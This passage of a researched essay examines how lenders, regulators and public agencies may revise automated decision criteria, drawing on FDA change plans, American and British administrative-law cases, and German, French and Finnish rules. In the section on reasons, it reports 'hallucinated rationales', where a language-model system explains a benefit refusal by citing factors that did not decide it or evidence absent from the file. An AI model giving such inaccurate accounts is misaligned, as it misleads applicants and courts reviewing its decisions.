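If every update needs approval, organisations may leave a model unchanged after it has become inaccurate. The FDA figures partly support this objection, because about 95% of the devices in the study had no plan and would need separate authorisation for each significant change. Dabek and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may be missing an opportunity to improve their devices. But the number of plans doesn't show how many devices have become less accurate, and some manufacturers may not need to retrain.

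For a lender, waiting for evidence may matter more than waiting for approval. Suppose 600 applicants a year score exactly 60 and their default rate rises from 5% to 9%. If a review delays a higher cut-off by three months, the lender makes 150 more of these loans and has about 6 extra defaults. If the lender must wait two years to see whether borrowers repay, it makes 1,200 such loans and has about 48 extra defaults. Finding an earlier sign of repayment trouble would help more than abolishing the review.

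A delay can also give an organisation time to find a harmful update, such as those after which Davis and colleagues' model identified a smaller share of readmissions. In an emergency, a hospital can usually stop using a faulty model without approval, but it may then have no replacement.

The AI Act exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly, which also gives lenders a reason to keep old models. Faster approval would not remove this incentive, because providers of credit-scoring systems already assess their own changes.

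### How much a plan can permit

Planned changes do not need repeated approval, but a plan broad enough to be useful may permit very different decisions. Suppose the lender's plan lets each weight move by up to 20% from its June value and the cut-off vary between 58 and 64. The plan would allow the September rule, which moves two weights by the full 20%, from 10 points to 12 and from 5 to 4, and sets the cut-off at 62.

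If an applicant scored S points in June, a later version could give her anything from 0.8S to 1.2S. She can be certain of approval only if 0.8S is at least 64, which requires a June score of 80. She can be certain of refusal only if 1.2S is below 58, which means a June score of about 48 or less. The lender could therefore follow its plan and still either approve or refuse anyone who scored from 50 to 75 in June.

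A stricter plan might fix the cut-off at 60 and let the weights move by only 5%. Anyone with a June score of 65 or more would then be safe from falling below it. But the lender could not have released the September version, and it might need to ask for a new plan just when a recession made a larger change urgent.

Acceptance criteria can exclude versions that would cause too many defaults. They would not have prevented the 1,200 reversed decisions, because the total number of defaults stayed the same. A lender could also test new versions on past applicants and limit how many decisions may change, but none of these four regimes specifically requires such a limit.

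The danger of an overly broad plan depends partly on who reviews it. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define their first assessment under the AI Act. A credit-scoring provider both writes and assesses its own plan, so it is tempted to make the plan broad. In the United States, the FDA reviews each planned modification before it authorises a plan. The low number of plans also suggests that they are not an easy way around FDA review, since more manufacturers would presumably want one if it let them change almost anything.

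Outsiders may struggle to judge how strict the FDA's review is. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits which found that FDA submissions persistently lacked the technical detail needed to evaluate models and their changes. American law limits one way planned changes could gradually lower standards. A manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA authorised before any planned changes were made.

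### People who relied on the old rule

The FDA requires a modified device to remain safe and effective for its intended patients, and manufacturers should consider differences such as age, sex and race. The AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, so an unplanned update that made decisions less accurate for one ethnic group might need a new assessment. These requirements can protect members of a group that an update would harm, but not an individual's expectation that the old rule will continue.

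That omission matters less in medicine than in lending, because a stroke patient wants the best recommendation available today and has rarely planned around last quarter's threshold. The applicant who saved €8,000 after reading her June notice was relying on the old rule. Her lender could still test, document and lawfully release the September version, and then refuse her again.

Colorado's law comes closest to helping someone in her position. If she lived there, she could ask for a review of the refusal by a trained person with authority to change it, as far as that was commercially reasonable. The reviewer could take the June notice into account, but would not have to honour it.

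## How administrative law lets officials change their criteria

Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, lets officials change their criteria often, and sometimes in the middle of a case. But it sets conditions on policy changes, so a public agency has less freedom to ignore people who relied on the old policy than a private lender, which can usually change its rule without considering them.

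### How discretion works

Suppose the hypothetical lender were a public loan fund, with officials who score applications by hand. The statute that created it might authorize loans to "people in need who are likely to repay" without specifying how many years in a job or how much in savings is enough. An official has to decide whether each applicant fits the description, and more than one answer may be lawful. Lawyers call this freedom to choose among lawful decisions administrative discretion.

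The official normally gives reasons, and a refused applicant can ask a court to review them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". According to the US Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), this means checking that the agency examined the relevant data and rationally connected the facts to its choice. The court doesn't ask whether it would have made the loan itself, so two officials could decide the same application differently and both decisions could survive review.

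Legislators accept this discretion partly because they can't foresee every case. A statute written in 2005 might not mention people who find all their work through an app and have no employer, but an official can still judge from their tax returns whether they are likely to repay a loan. Discretion also lets officials consider individual circumstances. An applicant may have only a year in her job because she spent the previous ten caring for her father, and a points table would give her the same score as someone who has been fired repeatedly.

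A standard can also be harder to exploit than a precise limit. In Britain, people with more than £16,000 in savings normally can't get Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit. If that limit were the only rule, someone with £20,000 could give £5,000 to her sister and apply the next day. Officials therefore have to judge why a claimant parted with money, and they may count what she gave away in order to qualify but not what she used to pay off a debt.

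People can exploit standards too. An applicant knows more about her own circumstances than the official does, so she can exaggerate her need. Officials may also use their discretion to favour friends or supporters, although the Colombian officials who falsified poverty records did this under a precise formula.

### When it is cheaper to decide in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of precise and open-ended laws. It defines a rule as a law whose content the authorities work out before people act, and a standard as one whose content they work out afterwards. "Do not drive above 90 km/h" is a rule, and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard.

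Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed the law is. A points table with 200 entries is still a rule, and "likely to repay" is a very short standard. If a rule treats carers unfairly, the authorities may be able to fix it by adding a line about carers, without switching to a standard.

A rule costs more to write, while a standard costs more to apply. Let F be the cost of working out a rule, a the cost of applying it to one case, and s the cost of deciding one case under a standard. For n cases, the rule is cheaper if F + an < sn, which means that

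n > F/(s − a).

Suppose the loan fund must spend €200,000 on research to write a good points table. An official could then score an application for €20, whereas judging it from scratch costs €220. The table would save €200 per application, so the fund would recover the research cost after 1,000 applications. With 10,000 applications, the fund would spend €400,000 with the table and €2.2 million without it. With 200, it would spend €204,000 with the table and €44,000 without it.

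Applicants also have costs. If each spends €100 on advice about how the standard applies to her, but would spend only €20 under the table, the table pays for itself after about 714 applications. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires, which is another advantage of rules.

Suppose also that the table's error rate is 2 percentage points higher than that of careful officials, and each mistake costs €5,000. That adds €100 to the average cost per application, so the table now needs about 1,111 applications to pay for itself. If drift widens the gap to 6 points, the added cost is €300 and the table never pays for itself, however many people apply. The fund could update the table, but if each update costs another €200,000 in research, each new version has to be used for enough applications to recover that amount.

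An agency can begin with a standard and write a rule once it has seen enough cases. By then it should know more about which features matter, so writing the rule may take less research. But it will have judged the first applicants by criteria they could not look up.

### Making policy one case at a time

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the US Supreme Court allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to change the criteria it applied to a group of company managers. Their company, which controlled several utilities, was reorganising under the SEC's supervision. While the SEC was considering the plans, sixteen officers and directors bought about 7.5% of the company's preferred stock. They expected to exchange it for shares in the new company, as other holders could.

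No law or regulation prohibited the purchases, and the SEC accepted that the managers had acted in good faith, but it still made them surrender the stock for what they had paid plus 4% interest. In 1943 the Supreme Court rejected this order because the SEC had relied on earlier court decisions that did not support it. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result for a different reason. Drawing on its own experience, it argued that managers who buy stock during a reorganisation have a conflict of interest, because they can influence both the price and the plan. This time the Court upheld the order.

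The two decisions established that a court must judge an agency's action only by the reasons the agency gave for it, and can't uphold the action by supplying better ones. The 1947 decision also gave agencies a broad choice between making general rules and developing policy in individual cases. The Court said that agencies should use rules as far as possible, but that they may need to decide case by case when they face a problem they could not have foreseen, know too little to settle on a rule, or find that cases vary too much for one.

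A policy made in this way applies to people who acted before it existed. The Court thought this was sometimes acceptable. It weighed the harm of applying a new standard to past conduct against the harm of a result that would defeat the statute's purpose.

Justice Robert Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Felix Frankfurter. Jackson mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem the agency had never faced. His more serious objection was that the SEC had not committed itself to treating the next managers the same way. The SEC had declined to adopt a general rule because it might be unfair, for example to managers who had bought shares incidentally and not as part of a plan to benefit from the reorganisation. Jackson thought this left the SEC free to take some people's shares and overlook others' without ever explaining how it chose.

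Lawson and Postell (2024) argue that lawyers have read too much into the 1947 decision. They think making law through individual cases raises serious constitutional questions, and they note that only four justices supported the opinion. The Supreme Court has not accepted this argument. In 2025 it repeated that agencies may generally develop standards through either general rules or individual cases, unless Congress says otherwise.

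### Admitting a change and weighing reliance

The SEC had no earlier policy on these purchases, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, changed an existing policy on swearing. It had generally not acted against a broadcaster if someone swore once in passing and didn't mean the word literally. In 2004 it dropped this exemption, and it later found that Fox had broken the indecency rules when Cher and Nicole Richie swore at award shows in 2002 and 2003.

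In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the FCC's decision to stop exempting isolated expletives from its indecency rules. The Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The FCC had openly dropped the exemption, and its reasons included that technology now made it easier to bleep out a word. An agency has to explain more if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

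Fox still escaped liability for the two broadcasts. In 2012 the Court ruled that the FCC had not given the network fair notice, because it announced the stricter policy only after the shows had aired. This is hard to reconcile with *Chenery*, in which the managers lost their profits without any warning. One difference is that the FCC was condemning past broadcasts, while the SEC was deciding whether to approve a pending plan.

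Reliance mattered more in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2012 the department had created DACA, a programme that let people who had come to the United States illegally as children stay and work for two years at a time. About 700,000 people had joined. In 2017, after the attorney general advised that DACA was unlawful, the department decided to end it.

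The Court accepted that the department could end DACA but set the decision aside, by five votes to four, because of how the department had made it. The department had not considered whether to stop issuing work permits while still protecting people from deportation. It had also ignored what people had done in reliance on the programme, such as starting degrees, opening businesses and buying homes. The government replied that DACA gave them no legal rights and only ever promised two years. The Court said this might make their reliance weaker, but the department still had to consider it. After doing so, it could have decided that other interests mattered more, or given people more time to prepare.

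The department had tried to add better reasons in 2018, once the case was in court. The Court refused to consider them, relying on the principle from *Chenery* that an agency must defend a decision with the reasons it gave at the time.

### The vaping applications

In *Wages and White Lion*, the applicants complained that the FDA had changed its criteria after they applied. Under a 2009 law, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product. The FDA must refuse unless the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". It has to weigh the chance that smokers will switch to the product against the chance that nonsmokers will take it up.

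In 2016 the FDA decided that this law covered vapes. It let companies keep selling vapes that were already on the market while they prepared their applications, and a court eventually set an application deadline of 9 September 2020. Before the deadline, the FDA issued documents and presentations about what applications should include. It said it would require no specific studies and that companies could choose which products to compare theirs with, as long as they explained why. It also described marketing plans as "critical". These plans set out how a company would keep its products away from children.

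Two small companies, Triton and Vapetasia, applied on the last day to sell liquids with flavours such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". Both submitted marketing plans and a review of the scientific literature. Vapetasia added a survey in which about 83% of respondents said vaping had helped them quit smoking. Altogether, more than 500 companies applied for over 6.5 million products.

In July 2021 the FDA wrote in an internal memo that an application to sell flavoured vapes had a "fatal flaw" if it lacked both a randomised trial and a study that followed the same people over time. In a second memo, in August, it said it would also consider other strong evidence, but it withdrew that memo eight days later. The FDA then began refusing applications in bulk. It told Triton and Vapetasia that they had not shown that their flavours had enough benefit over tobacco-flavoured vapes to outweigh the risk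 to young people. It had not evaluated the companies' marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency".

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the companies in 2024. It reviewed five occasions when the FDA had given instructions, and said they explained why every vape manufacturer in the country had prepared its application the same way. The court concluded that the FDA could not claim it had given fair notice.

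In April 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on most points. It started from the principle that "an agency should not mislead regulated entities", but found the FDA's guidance too vague to have committed the agency to much. The phrase "no specific studies" meant that many kinds of study might be good enough, and the FDA had warned that literature reviews were weaker evidence. The companies' own review had found too little evidence to tell whether flavours help people quit. The FDA had never told applicants to compare their flavours with tobacco, but it had stressed comparisons and the appeal of sweet flavours to children. The Court added that both applications contained such comparisons, so the companies seemed to have understood.

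The companies also argued that the FDA had secretly applied the "fatal flaw" test. The FDA denied it, and the Court said it could question the denial only with strong evidence of bad faith. The FDA's 2020 guidance had made products like theirs look like a lower priority for enforcement, but the Court did not treat a belief about enforcement priorities as serious reliance. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which car dealers had relied for decades on a policy about overtime pay.

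The ruling makes vague guidance safer for an agency than clear guidance. If the FDA had promised to accept literature reviews, it would have had to admit that it was changing its position. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result, but described the vagueness as reasonable flexibility for companies in choosing which evidence to submit.

### What the Court left open

The FDA no longer disputed that it had been wrong to ignore the marketing plans after calling them critical. It argued that the mistake was harmless because it had later read very similar plans from other companies and refused them as well. The Fifth Circuit had held that a mistake is harmless only if the law would have required the same decision anyway. The Supreme Court called this test too strict but suggested that the FDA's might be too lenient, and sent the question back to the Fifth Circuit. The Regulatory Review's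 *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court gave the lower court little additional guidance.

The Court also assumed, without deciding, that an agency has to explain a departure from guidance that was never binding. It did not decide whether the FDA should have made its comparison with tobacco flavours a formal rule. To make such a rule, an American agency normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments. The FDA proposed a rule on applications in 2019 but did not finalise it until October 2021, after it had begun refusing products.

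Companies soon took up that last question. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected a version of the argument based on the tobacco law's own procedure for setting product standards. The court described the comparison as "a balancing test, not a ban", according to the FDA Law Blog. But in August, in an opinion by Judge Smith (2026), a panel cancelled the FDA's refusals in a case brought by NicQuid and other companies. The panel relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, according to Keller and Heckman, the law firm that represented the companies. The panel held that the comparison was a substantive rule, which the FDA could not adopt by deciding individual applications.

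This limits the freedom agencies gained from *Chenery*, at least in the states the Fifth Circuit covers. The SEC was dealing with one company in that case, whereas the FDA estimates that its first wave of refusals covered about 1.2 million products. Kaplow's analysis suggests that an agency with so many similar cases should usually settle its criteria in advance.

The decision has already helped other applicants. Charlie's Holdings announced that the FDA withdrew refusals of 280 of its products on 18 November, citing the NicQuid case (Tobacco Reporter, *FDA Rescinds MDOs for 280 Charlie’s Holdings Products*, 2026). The products went back into review, so the company still has no permission to sell them. Another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, has since upheld the FDA's refusal of three applications for flavoured products (Curley, *4th Circ. Won't Undo FDA Denial Of Flavored Vape Sales*,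 2026). Triton and Vapetasia themselves lost a case about menthol products in June (Tobacco Reporter, *5th Circ. Backs FDA’s Block on Vape Marketing*, 2026).

### Policies that are too rigid or secret

British courts have also dealt with officials who follow a policy too strictly. In the 1960s, a statute said the Board of Trade "may" make grants towards new industrial equipment. The Board decided not to pay for any item that cost less than £25. The British Oxygen Company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, so it got nothing for them.

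In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that a department handling many similar applications could adopt a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided officials remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. British Oxygen lost because officials had listened to its arguments before refusing its application. Officials must therefore consider an applicant's request for an exception, but they may still refuse it.

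*Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) concerned a secret detention policy. The British government's published policy on foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences was to release them while they waited for deportation, unless there was a good reason to detain them. In April 2006 it emerged that more than 1,000 had been freed without anyone considering whether to deport them. Officials responded by detaining nearly everyone, and continued to do so until September 2008 without changing the published policy. They gave detainees reasons meant to look consistent with that policy.

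The UK Supreme Court held that officials acted unlawfully when they applied an unpublished, near-total ban on release from detention instead of their published policy. Officials have to follow their published policy unless they have a good reason not to, and people need to know the policy actually in use so that they can argue about how it applies to them. The ban also broke the rule against refusing to consider exceptions.

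The government argued that it could lawfully have detained Lumba under the published policy anyway. A majority of the judges held that his detention was still false imprisonment, but awarded him only £1 because the secret policy had made no difference to the outcome. They thus considered harm when setting compensation, while American courts consider it when deciding whether an agency has to reconsider at all.

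Lumba could prove his case because the government's internal documents were disclosed. Triton and Vapetasia also had internal FDA memos, but the memos contradicted each other and the FDA denied relying on them. A ban on secret criteria therefore helps only people who can find out what officials did.

### What an applicant could ask of a public fund

Under these cases, officials may revise their criteria if they give honest reasons, tell people which policy applies, consider those who relied on the old one, and can defend the decision in court. Suppose the public loan fund refuses the applicant in June and tells her that €8,000 in savings would have been enough. She saves the money, but in September the fund adopts a new points table and refuses her again.

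An American court would expect the fund to acknowledge the change and give a good reason for it, such as evidence that savings had become a weaker sign of repayment. She could object if the fund had never considered people who saved because of its notices. After *Wages and White Lion*, though, a court might decide that three months of saving was not serious reliance. In Britain, the fund could not keep publishing the June table while privately using the September one, and its officials would have to listen if she asked for an exception.

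A British court might even hold the fund to a clear promise, though our applicant's notice did not contain one. In 1999 the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing a nursing home where it had promised a small group of severely disabled residents they could live for life.

If a rejected loan applicant won her case, she would probably get a new decision rather than a loan. The managers in *Chenery* won their first case in 1943, but the SEC then gave a better reason for its order and still made them give up the shares.

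## Whether the case for official discretion extends to automated systems

Suppose the public loan fund replaces the officials who score its applications with a model that it retrains every quarter. It might claim for the model the freedom that administrative law gives officials, using an argument from analogy:

1. Officials may revise their criteria as they meet new cases.
2. This is acceptable because they must give reasons and notice, and courts can review what they do.
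3. Reasons, notice and review can constrain an automated system equally well.
4. So an automated system may revise its criteria too.

The court cases on officials broadly support the first two steps, although the vaping litigation showed how vague an agency's notice can be. The third step is harder to defend, but *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) offers some support for it. Administrative law developed to deal with human decision-makers whose reasoning is opaque, even in matters of life and death, and some of its rules carry over to software. For example, officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. An auditor can apply the same test to the data that trained a model and the data it uses in each case.

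### Reasons that did not produce the decision

Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave, so review achieves little if those reasons had nothing to do with the decision. This can happen when a language model writes the explanation. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes "hallucinated rationales", in which a system refuses a benefit claim and then cites factors that did not determine the outcome, or evidence that isn't in the file.

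Caputo replies that officials have the same problem. Psychologists have found that people often can't report what influenced their judgements and instead construct a reason afterwards. An examiner who refuses a disability claim may not know whether her stated reasons were the real ones.

There is also evidence that officials' decisions depend on things they would not give as reasons. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, where magistrates chose whether to release someone on a personal bond or require a secured bond with a cash amount. Outcomes in similar cases matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate heard them, but only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance, when different magistrates did.

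The magistrates seem to have been applying different rules. The cases were similar only according to court records, which left out some of what the magistrates knew. But those missing details can't easily explain the fall from 76% to 55%, because they would also make a magistrate look inconsistent with herself. Manchanda and colleagues set aside about 18% of cases, which no good simple model could predict, and fitted a short decision tree to each magistrate. For 17 of the 21, the tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. The models for two magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A young defendant's result could therefore depend on who was sitting that day, which no magistrate would give as a reason for a decision.

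This evidence weakens the objection but does not prove step 3. If officials often give reasons that did not drive their decisions, the law constrains them less than step 2 assumes. That could be a reason to supervise officials more closely rather than to give machines the same latitude.

Software has one advantage, which is that an auditor can rerun it with different facts. If the stated reason for a refusal is low savings, but the result is the same at any plausible level of savings, the explanation was misleading. Caputo proposes checks like this, as well as comparing every citation with the file. The fund can therefore meet the demand for true reasons better than an official could if it uses a simple points table, but with a language model that writes its own explanations, it can do so only if somebody carries out these checks.

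### One update and thousands of decisions

An official who adopts a bad criterion affects the people whose files she handles, while a bad update to an automated system affects everyone who applies after its release. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast between judges and the people who train language models. Legal precedents develop slowly through individual cases, so other courts have time to correct them, but a choice built into a model can be repeated across millions of interactions as soon as the model is in use.

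The reply is that software is also easier to repair. Suppose the loan fund decides 10,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 200 people, of whom 10 complain. If dozens of officials made the mistakes for different reasons, correcting those 10 cases leaves the other 190 people without loans. If a single software error caused all 200 refusals, one successful complaint could expose it. A court could order the fund to fix the error and rerun all 10,000 applications, which would identify everyone affected, including those who never complained.

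That repair works only if the fund has kept the old version and the applicants' data. It also can't correct a mistake the fund made because it never asked about something relevant. And some of the 200 will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate by the time the court rules. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision made by a flawed system could leave millions of people uncertain of their status, many of whom the flaw never affected. Courts may therefore prefer to leave the decisions in force while the agency corrects the problem, unless the system has systematically refused people who qualified.

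It would be better to examine a large change before it takes effect. Caputo's article is about what it calls the "scrutable state", a government whose actions outsiders can understand and trace to somebody responsible. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". For systems that agencies rely on to make rules or decide cases, Caputo proposes three additions to administrative law:

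- The agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording the system's purpose, data, tests, monitoring and every change of version. Courts could review it along with the rest of the agency's record.
- A "material model change" would oblige the agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects.
- Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had audited the system to a set standard. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

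A change could be material because it alters outcomes, the factors that drive them, the groups affected or the basic design of the model. This would cover an update like the private lender's in September, which could reverse 1,200 decisions without changing the totals. If the public fund made the same update, it would be material under Caputo's proposal because it would make employment more important and savings less so, which affects what evidence applicants should present.

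It is less clear how much procedure the fund would then have to follow. Caputo describes notice and an explanation as lighter than the full process for making a rule, but also argues that an update that materially changes the standard amends the rule and should go through the existing amendment process. The September update could be described either way. Caputo also accepts that if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the models, the dossier will become one more layer of paperwork and the proposal will have failed.

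### Who gave the system a choice

Officials have discretion because a legislature gave it to them, and no legislature has given any to a model. A model may therefore seem to have no authority to revise anything.

The fund has a good answer as long as its own staff choose the criteria. The statute authorises the fund to lend to people in need who are likely to repay, and staff can use a model to apply their view of what that means. Nobody objects to officials using a printed points table, which has no legal authority of its own either.

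The answer is weaker if the choice results from retraining. An official who proposed the September weights would have to explain why the fund should favour steady workers over savers. A learning algorithm could arrive at the same weights by minimising prediction error, without anyone at the fund considering the question. Caputo calls it "value laundering" when an agency presents a contestable choice as a technical result, and would require agencies to record how they settled such choices.

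A software company that retrains the fund's model has an even weaker claim to discretion, because the legislature entrusted the decision to the fund. The company may also insist that its methods are secret. Caputo suggests that courts examine such material confidentially, and argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights. A private lender differs because it needs no statute to let it choose its borrowers, though it must obey laws such as those against discrimination.

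### Discretion in training a language model

Language model developers give a great deal of discretion to annotators, whom no legislature has appointed. In a common training method, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer uses its scores to train the language model. According to Buyl and colleagues, Anthropic largely let its annotators rely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, while OpenAI selected annotators partly by how well they agreed with its researchers.

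Buyl and colleagues measured this discretion in two public safety datasets, HH and PKU. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o judge which of two paired responses better followed each principle, or whether neither did. For example, if someone asks for medical help, "Take an aspirin" may be the more helpful answer, while "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts. The principles conflicted like this in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, or no principle favoured either.

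When the principles that applied all favoured the same response, human annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time in HH and 14.4% in PKU. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. They used the annotators' choices in cases where principles conflicted to infer how the annotators ranked the principles. They then did the same for models and counted how many pairs of principles each model ranked in the opposite order from the humans. A random ranking would differ from the human one on about 50% of pairs. The table shows the results for HH.

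| Who chose | Choices against agreed principles | Pairs of principles ranked in the opposite order from humans |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3 before training with rewards | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3 after training with rewards | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 20.5% |
| Mistral before training with rewards | 8.0% | 39.1% |
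| Mistral after training with rewards | 9.1% | 43.9% |

The reward models reproduced the annotators' priorities fairly well, but training with these reward models brought neither language model closer to those priorities. The small increases in the last column are within the margin of error. A developer therefore can't assume that a language model will weigh principles as its annotators did, even if the reward model does.

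The 28.9% figure does not show that annotators disobeyed instructions, because they were not working from these 21 principles. GPT-4o also decided what each principle favoured, and it may have made mistakes. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because it was being checked against its own judgments. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow their training more closely.

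Buyl and colleagues conclude that a list of principles is not enough to control how a model applies them. If the loan fund used a language model to judge who is "in need", the model would weigh hardship against the chance of repayment in a way nobody at the fund had chosen. A new version might weigh them differently even if the written instructions stayed the same. The fund could detect this by testing both versions on the same applications, but it would first have to recognise that changing the model might change the fund's criteria.

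### Whether a model can hear an argument

Officials who follow a firm policy must still listen to anyone with something new to say, as the House of Lords held in the *British Oxygen* case. Suppose the applicant tells the fund in September that she saved €2,000 because its June notice said that €8,000 would have been enough. An official could make an exception for her. A points model has no field for this information, so she gets 56 points and her application fails.

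A language model could read her letter and recommend a loan, but it is harder to know whether the recommendation depended on the merits of her argument. The fund would want to check that the same argument helped other applicants, and that a bad argument in polished prose did not. It could test this by rewriting letters without changing the facts, though some officials would probably fail such a test too.

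The usual reply is to have people hear the arguments. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany* how German law does this. Authorities that automate decisions must consider relevant facts a person supplies that the automated process would miss. In tax cases, software picks out unusual returns for staff to check, staff select others at random, and taxpayers can ask for an official in a special section of the return.

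The bail study suggests that such hearings matter. Manchanda and colleagues read a sample of 100 decisions that their models could not predict, and traced all of them to errors on forms, charges in other counties, or details missing from the data. In two family-assault cases with similar records, a magistrate's notes showed that the decisions differed because one attack had been more violent. A model restricted to the court data would have treated the two cases alike.

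Officials who hear from applicants can also help improve the criteria. An official who meets several applicants with short work histories because they were caring for a parent may propose that the fund count years of care. Retraining a model on employment and savings can change the weight of each, but it can't reveal that caring matters, because nobody recorded it. In this respect, retraining is a poor substitute for the learning from new cases described in step 1. The fund can make up for this if staff who hear exceptions report what they learn to the model's designers.

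### Where Germany, France and Finland draw the line

Germany's general law on administrative procedure bars full automation where officials have discretion. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which dates from 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, meaning room to judge whether a legal condition applies (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that this leaves the legislature, not the administration, to decide which procedures are suitable.

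Aviation fees show how the German rule works. A 2024 paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, explains that the aviation authority could not yet issue automated fee notices, even with a planned change to the aviation law, because the regulations set a range for each fee and an official had to choose a figure within it. Replacing the range with a fixed amount would remove that obstacle, though only lawmakers could change the amount later.

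The German rule is less firm than this suggests. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe borderline cases in which an authority has bound its own discretion through internal guidelines, or the facts leave only one lawful choice. The tax and welfare codes instead allow automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Bavaria's 2022 digital law omits the ban on automating discretionary decisions but requires regular checks of the algorithms and offline access to advice and hearings. An automated decision that breaches section 35a is not necessarily void, although it may be if the case called for discretion. In practice, few decisions have been fully automated, and these mainly concern broadcasting fees and vehicle registration. Parliament amended the Administrative Procedure Act in July 2026, and the changes recommended by the Bundestag's interior committee included accepting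 email where the law requires writing.

French law restricts public bodies from making decisions solely by algorithms that change their own rules. The leading case is *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, from the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court. A group of senators had challenged a law that allowed public bodies to make some individual decisions solely by algorithm. The court upheld the law because the body has to define the rules and criteria in advance. It held that an algorithm able to revise the rules it applies can't be the sole basis for such a decision unless the body controls and validates the revisions.

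The body must also understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. So a French loan fund could retrain its points table each quarter if staff checked and approved the result, but it could not let the table adjust itself overnight. A manager's approval would not be enough if nobody at the fund could explain the model. If the fund can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't rely on the algorithm alone. And when someone asks the fund to reconsider, it must not leave the new decision to the algorithm.

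In 2023 the Conseil constitutionnel listed the ruling among its precedents on algorithms when it reviewed a law on video surveillance for the Paris Olympics. It accepted the surveillance partly because people would keep control over any changes to the software. An intermediate case, covered in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), concerned the algorithms that universities use to sort applications. The Conseil required each university to publish its criteria, but only after the national admissions round had ended. Publication at that point helps a rejected applicant challenge the result, but comes too late for her to plan that year's application.

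Finland's rules are part of its Administrative Procedure Act and took effect on 1 May 2023. An authority may automate a decision if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. For example, an official could decide that ten years of caring for a parent should count as employment, and the software could calculate the score. The software must follow processing rules that people drew up in advance. A points table would seem to qualify even if analysts had estimated its weights with a learning algorithm, provided officials adopted the table as the rule. A neural network would not qualify if nobody could write it down as rules. People must generally be able to ask for a free review of an automated decision, and the authority can't automate that review.

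Germany, France and Finland all let public bodies change the criteria that software applies, but they differ over who has to make the change. In Germany, the legislature usually has to make it, at least where the law leaves no discretion. In France and Finland, the public body can make it, as long as people in that body control the rules.

### Which parts of the analogy survive

For a public body, the analogy with official discretion holds best when staff choose the criteria and software applies them. If the loan fund keeps every version of the criteria, it can give more accurate reasons for a decision than an official can, and it can correct a mistake for everyone affected. Before changing the criteria, it should still have to explain why and consider people who relied on the old ones, just as an agency staffed entirely by officials would. The analogy is much weaker where the statute calls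 for someone to weigh facts that the system doesn't record. In those cases the fund needs an official who can make exceptions, and under German law it could not fully automate the decision without a special provision.

A private lender can't use the argument in the same way, because step 2 isn't true of it. Explanation laws may require it to give reasons for a refusal, but it generally doesn't have to justify a change of criteria or consider people who saved because of its notices. It may revise its rule because the law leaves it free to choose its customers, but that freedom doesn't give its applicants the protections that make official discretion acceptable. Before the lender could claim that its updates are as fair as an agency's, it would have to accept similar duties, or lawmakers would have to impose them.

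The biggest difference is between updates that a person approves and updates that a system makes itself. When a model adjusts its own weights overnight, nobody has decided that the new criteria are better or can give the reason for adopting them until an analyst works out what changed. Some applicants may have been refused by then. Limits set in advance can reduce the damage, as in the change plans for medical devices, but the people who set them can explain only why they allowed a range of rules, not why the system adopted a particular one.

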